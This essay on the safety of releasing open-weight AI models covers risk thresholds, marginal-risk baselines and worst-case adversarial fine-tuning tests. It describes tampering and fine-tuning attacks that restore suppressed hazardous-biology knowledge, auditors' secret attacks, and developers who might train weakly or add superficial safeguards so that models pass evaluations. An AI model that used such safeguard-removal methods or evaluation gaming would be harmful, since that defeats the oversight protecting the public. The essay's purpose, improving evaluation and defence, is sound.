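| No measurable advance on the best open model | None | Small steps accumulate |
| Fixed limit of 100, less 4 points for error | Sixth | Somebody has to know where danger begins |
| At most 15 points above a baseline frozen at 80 | Sixth | The old baseline becomes harder to reproduce |
| A total of 20 points shared by all developers | Seventh | Somebody has to keep the account |

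*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* and Wallace and colleagues both say absolute risk should count, and OpenAI's High threshold and DeepSeek's red lines are attempts to set fixed limits on it. Such limits are difficult to set because, as Williams and colleagues explain, catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, which makes absolute risk hard to quantify. That is a large part of why companies prefer comparisons. A review of companies' safety policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored every company below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could check. It also marked down Google DeepMind for letting comparisons with competitors justify deployment. A limit on a model's measured ability is easier to apply than a limit on the probability of disaster, and it would be a considerable improvement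 even if experts disagreed about the exact number.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It mainly warns that, with a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Freezing the baseline and capping the increase above it is arithmetically the same as setting a fixed limit, but it is more practical because a developer can measure the increase in a study with human participants, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

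Researchers have already used baselines with little or no AI use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of an attack without language models, from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for scenarios such as ransomware against small businesses, comparing a world with no significant use of AI to one in which every attacker uses it fully. This comparison estimates AI's total contribution across all releases. It doesn't isolate the contribution of a particular release, so a developer would still need to compare the new model with existing ones.

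The frozen baseline gets harder to maintain over time, and Meta has already abandoned its internet-only baseline. Researchers can still bar a control group from using AI, but such a group will become less and less representative of real attackers.

**Cumulative accounting.** *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable. In a framework written for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether capability trends have changed the appropriate release threshold.

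That framework combines a comparison with a fixed limit. It applies only to open-weight models near the frontier and sorts them into three zones based on four factors together: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how much harm society can absorb. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights because the remaining risk is acceptable even for modified versions. In the yellow zone, the developer should stage or restrict access. A model that crosses a red line stays unpublished until the developer has evaluated it again. Because society's resilience is one of the factors, the same model can change zones depending on whether defences improve.

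Comparison with existing models works least well for deciding how thoroughly to test a model. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard evaluation for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. Under this scheme, a model with a given level of hacking ability would need less testing as hosted models improve. By the time OpenAI announced that its hosted Astra model had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, an open model could be well below the frontier and still be able to do serious damage. The red lines apply however a model compares with others, but a developer that has done only a simplified evaluation is less likely to discover that its model has crossed one. It would be safer to base the depth of testing on a model's absolute ability and compare it with other models afterwards.

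Özcan and colleagues would rely on comparison much less. They propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. Most models could stay fully open. For more dangerous ones, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, as with the medical data in the UK Biobank, or researchers could work with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. They leave the thresholds to government safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, so the strength of the proposal depends on the limits those bodies agree on.

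If only one company adopts a fixed limit and a competitor publishes a model beyond it, the cautious company gives up the benefits of release and may protect nobody. An exception modelled on OpenAI's conditions could address this. The cautious company would have to run its own tests on the competitor's model, show that its model was no cheaper to run and no easier to retrain than the competitor's, and state publicly that it was publishing a model above its own limit. The public statement matters most, because it would stop a dangerous release from passing as a routine one.

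No single developer can keep track of the whole series of models that all the companies release. The American and British testers are in the best position to do so because they run the same tests on models from many companies. But they depend on companies to act on the results, and Moonshot kept to its release date for Kimi K3 after the testers had published their results.

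## How much a fine-tuning test before release can rule out

A fixed limit on dangerous ability protects people from an open-weight model only if the developer can estimate how dangerous others could make the model. Worst-case fine-tuning is the most direct way to estimate this. OpenAI used it to argue that gpt-oss was safe to publish, and Meta has since committed to it for its own open releases.

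The reasoning is simple. A capable team trains the model to be as dangerous as possible. If the result stays below the danger threshold, attackers with less skill, money and data should stay below it too. For this to follow, four things have to be true:

- The developer's team is at least as good at the work as any attacker who matters.
- The team has suitable training data and tools.
- The tests used to score the modified model measure the real danger.
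- Nobody later finds a much better way to train the same weights.

### Why passing the test proves less than failing it

Suppose testers modify a model in 50 ways, and the most dangerous version scores 40 on a scale where danger begins at 60. They have shown that the model can reach 40. They have not shown that it cannot reach 60, because a method they didn't try might do better:

best score the testers found ≤ best score anyone could get

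A score above 60 would have settled the question, but a score below 60 gives only a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve, and an inability argument needs an upper bound. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe". Stronger simulated attacks on the weights bring the lower bound closer to the true maximum but do not produce an upper bound, so Tse and colleagues claim too much when they write that such attacks give "tighter upper bounds".

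It can move a long way, as Che, Casper and colleagues showed in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. They saved eight versions from each method, added one that other researchers had published, and attacked all 65 in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six were *tampering attacks*, which change a model's weights or its internal activity while it runs. The researchers scored the models on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, on which guessing earns about 25%. The table shows the results for the original model and the best version from each of four methods.

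| Version of the model | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

In tests that used prompts alone, the rerouted model seemed to have lost nearly all of its hazardous knowledge, but tampering brought almost all of it back. Fine-tuning was especially effective. With at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, it recovered more than 30 percentage points from every method that had left the model usable. A single step recovered over 25 points from six of the eight methods.

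These results are a good reason to require fine-tuning tests, but they also show how such tests can miss something. On the original Llama, the best prompt attack beat every tampering attack. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. That number fell to 60 when the UK AI Security Institute contributed attacks it had kept secret from most of the team. The method designed to resist tampering resisted eight of nine fine-tuning attacks, so a tester who had tried only a few could easily have passed it. The method also cut the model's conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12, which ruined it as a product.

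Che and colleagues worked only with versions of one small model, and their task was easier than a developer's in one respect. They knew the original score was 70%, so they could tell when they had recovered nearly everything, whereas a team trying to teach a model a new dangerous skill has no such score for comparison. A developer could check its team by first having it restore an ability that the developer had deliberately hidden or removed. Moonshot's unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been a suitable target.

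### Whether the developer is a good enough attacker

OpenAI met the requirement for a strong team better than almost any other developer could, because it ran the test with the system it uses to train its own reasoning models. The same test by a small company would be weaker evidence, since the model might stay harmless only because the company lacked the skill to make it harmful. Developers therefore have an incentive to train the model less effectively, which makes it look safer. OpenAI reduced this problem by letting outsiders criticise its method.

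Even a strong team can test only a small share of the possible attacks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps, algorithm and training data, and that testing every combination would be too expensive. Researchers don't yet know which combinations they can safely skip. Researchers have also concentrated on fine-tuning, although people can weaken a model's safety by merging it with another model, compressing it, or deleting some of its weights.

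The data requirement is harder to satisfy. OpenAI's training sets left out hazardous documents and unknown software flaws, which a determined attacker might obtain. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding training data is a serious obstacle to misuse. If it is, a developer can reasonably test with the data an attacker could get; otherwise, the developer should use the best data it has, including whatever it filtered out of the original training data.

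The modified model's score also has the weaknesses of the test that produced it. A few settings in its test nearly led Japan's AI Safety Institute to report that GLM-5.3 could barely write exploits. A developer could make the same mistake after fine-tuning and conclude from the low score that attackers would fail too. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests for gpt-oss were harmless stand-ins for important steps in an attack. In hacking, the use of stand-ins hardly mattered, because the model did well on the easiest exercises but could not complete any of the simulated networks without hints. In biology, the model beat experts on some tests and lost to them on others, so the conclusion depended on which tests best reflected laboratory work.

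### Which attackers the test represents

To say that weaker attackers will do no better, a developer has to know who counts as weaker. Tse and colleagues describe four groups who might misuse an open-weight model:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and similar tools.
- Skilled developers have one machine and publicly available fine-tuning software.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
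- Well-resourced actors have private data, and money and computing comparable to a developer's.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars who could not have built gpt-oss from scratch. That attacker falls somewhere between the professional teams and the well-resourced actors, so the test provides a lot of evidence about the first three groups but much less about a government programme.

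Attackers also differ in ways that a single ranking does not capture. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* separates technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It recommends that developers write down their assumptions about each before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. This would stop a developer from deciding afterwards that the attacker who succeeded was unrealistic. OpenAI specified its attacker's skill, budget and ability to collect data, but it set no time limit. Time matters a great deal for published weights because an attacker can keep a copy for years and wait for better methods.

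Novices can misuse a modified model without doing the modification themselves, because they can download a version that experts have already modified. An expert team is therefore the right one to test with. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, and that this helps them estimate an upper limit on how much the model could help novices. That extra expertise would make the test cautious only if novices had to do the training themselves.

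A harder case, which METR noted was outside its review, is a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss and publishes the result. Wallace and colleagues recognised that training for ordinary science could also produce dangerous skill, but their budget applies to one attacker who starts with the weights OpenAI released. Suppose the start-up, intending no harm, spends $20 million on a model for drug research. An attacker with $1 million can then start from that model, which brings the combined investment to $21 million.

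OpenAI could reasonably answer that the start-up should test its own model before publishing it. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU AI Act's Code of Practice similarly treats a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities as the provider of the new version. But the original developer can't make the start-up run a good test, or any test, so it should ask how dangerous the model could become after a large, legitimate investment as well as after a criminal one.

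### What more training did for GLM-5.3

Wallace and colleagues expected their fine-tuning to improve gpt-oss in particular dangerous areas but not to cause "dramatic shifts in general capabilities", because OpenAI had already trained it extensively with reinforcement learning. They found some improvement in biology and almost none in hacking.

A year later, Z.AI got far more out of additional training. The company says that post-training on an unchanged base produced all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2, including more than three times as many working attacks in two hours. GLM-5.2's weights had been public for two months when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, so anyone who had downloaded them already had a model whose base had that much room for improvement. Moonshot got a similar result when it trained Kimi K3 further to make K3.1 Pro.

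This seriously weakens Wallace and colleagues' reason for their expectation. GLM-5.2 was also a finished model, and according to CAISI the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, yet more post-training still brought large gains. Extensive earlier training is therefore poor evidence that a model is near its limit. The gpt-oss experiment weakens their reasoning further, because the fine-tuned model failed at hacking mostly because it was clumsy as an agent. Developers have since become much better at training agents, and models trained this way have also improved at hacking.

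The comparison with GLM-5.3 has limits, though. Z.AI can build a model from scratch, and OpenAI had explicitly excluded attackers with that ability. Z.AI also had its own training tasks, data and specialists, and may have spent far more than a few million dollars. It may have started from an earlier version of GLM-5.2 that nobody outside the company had. The base model of gpt-oss may also have less unused potential than GLM-5.2's. GLM-5.3 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's imagined attacker could have made gpt-oss dangerous, and it doesn't contradict OpenAI's measurements. It does show that OpenAI's August 2025 result applies only to the methods available at the time.

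Methods that only laboratories have today will probably become cheaper and more widely known. Attackers will also be able to train on the output of better models. Wallace and colleagues tried training gpt-oss on successful hacking solutions from a precursor to o3, but it did not help. An attacker could now collect such solutions from GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are much better at hacking. It is unknown whether gpt-oss could learn from these solutions, but OpenAI could find out fairly cheaply.

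Few attackers would go to that trouble, however, when they could simply use GLM-5.3. A developer therefore doesn't have to allow for every future advance, only for those that arrive while its model is still worth attacking. That period ends sooner for a model that others quickly surpass, and later for one that is unusually cheap to run. Put together, the developer needs

best tested score + what the testers missed + later gains while the model is worth attacking < danger threshold

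The test measures only the first of these quantities. The safety margin has to cover the other two, so it matters that OpenAI never published its biology thresholds. In hacking, gpt-oss was far from being able to carry out a serious attack, but later training has brought the fastest gains in that area.

### How few developers run the test

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

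The major releases since then have changed the picture only slightly.

| Release | Tested without refusals | Trained for dangerous skills | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Scores and an outline of the method |
| Inkling, July 2026 | Yes | Not described | The conclusion, without scores |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 | No, assessors used an API | No | An outside assessment |
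| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Hacking scores for the ordinary model |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Meta's rules assume retraining | Required by Meta's rules | A statement that it met the thresholds, with a full report promised |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Hacking scores with and without data filtering |

Thinking Machines' test of Inkling is at most a partial second example of a developer fine-tuning a model before release to see how dangerous it could become. The company tested what the model would do once it stopped refusing, but apparently not what it could learn from further training. Muse Spark Open may be a full second example, but Meta hasn't published its report yet. For other open-weight models, outsiders have no evidence that anyone tried to make the model more dangerous before releasing it.

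Skipping the test would matter less if the models resisted harmful retraining, but most developers do not try to make them resistant. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 1. Casper and colleagues report that even the best defences last for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when independent researchers attack them. If a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might still defeat its defences in a few minutes for tens of dollars.

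Developers already have tools for the simpler half of the test. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) is free software for testing open-weight models both with their safeguards and after removing them. Tse and colleagues cite it as finding that the difference in dangerous ability between the two versions grows with model size. Tests on a small model in a family may therefore make a larger one seem safer than it is. The toolkit doesn't replace the harder half, in which specialists spend weeks trying to teach the model something new.

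### Budgets, outside testers and retesting

Developers have no standard way of stating how hard they tried in a fine-tuning test. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers count training steps, tokens, computing or effort, which makes results hard to compare. A developer could make its result much more informative by reporting the score at several budgets, such as $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. If the score was still rising at the largest budget, the team stopped too early. If it had levelled off, spending more on the same method would probably raise it little, though a different method might raise it further.

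The largest budget should also exceed what the developer expects attackers to have. Che and colleagues compare this to buildings, which engineers design to carry several times their intended load. By that standard, a developer worried about attackers with $1 million should spend several million on its own test. Only large companies could afford this, but models near the open-weight frontier are already expensive to train, and developers of much weaker models don't need such a demanding test.

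Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release" and say that auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal workings. METR, which reviewed only the method for gpt-oss, had much less access. Outside teams should run their own attacks, since they have less reason to want a low score and may think of something the developer didn't, as the UK institute's secret attacks suggest. They could do this on the developer's computers, so that the weights don't leak before the release decision. Thinking Machines already proposes a stage of hosted fine-tuning before publication, and outside teams could run their attacks then.

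Governments could supply some of these testers, but the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Open-weight models need the review more than hosted ones do, because a developer can still withdraw a hosted model if the review misses a danger.

Casper and colleagues warn that developers may add superficial safeguards that defeat the usual evaluations. If every auditor runs the same fine-tuning attacks, a developer could train a model to resist those attacks while leaving it easy to retrain in some other way. Auditors should therefore keep some of their attacks secret and change them regularly.

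Tse and colleagues propose that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, agent abilities or form of release. The developer controls all of these changes. The GLM-5.3 case suggests also retesting when others become able to achieve much more by post-training similar models, which the developer doesn't control. Retesting can warn defenders and would show how large a margin the last release had needed, although it cannot recall weights that are already published.

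More detailed reporting could help attackers as well as auditors. Wallace and colleagues decided that the benefits of describing their method in general terms outweighed this risk. Casper and colleagues want more openness about methods and evaluations, which they consider essential to a rigorous science of managing these risks. Developers can largely achieve this openness while limiting the help to attackers. The public needs to know the threshold, the assumed attacker, the budget, the kinds of attack and the scores, none of which reveals how to build a weapon. Developers can share the training data and exact settings with auditors in confidence. The modified model is more hazardous than any of these documents because the developer has deliberately created the version it fears attackers could make. The developer must delete that model or guard it more closely than the one it releases.
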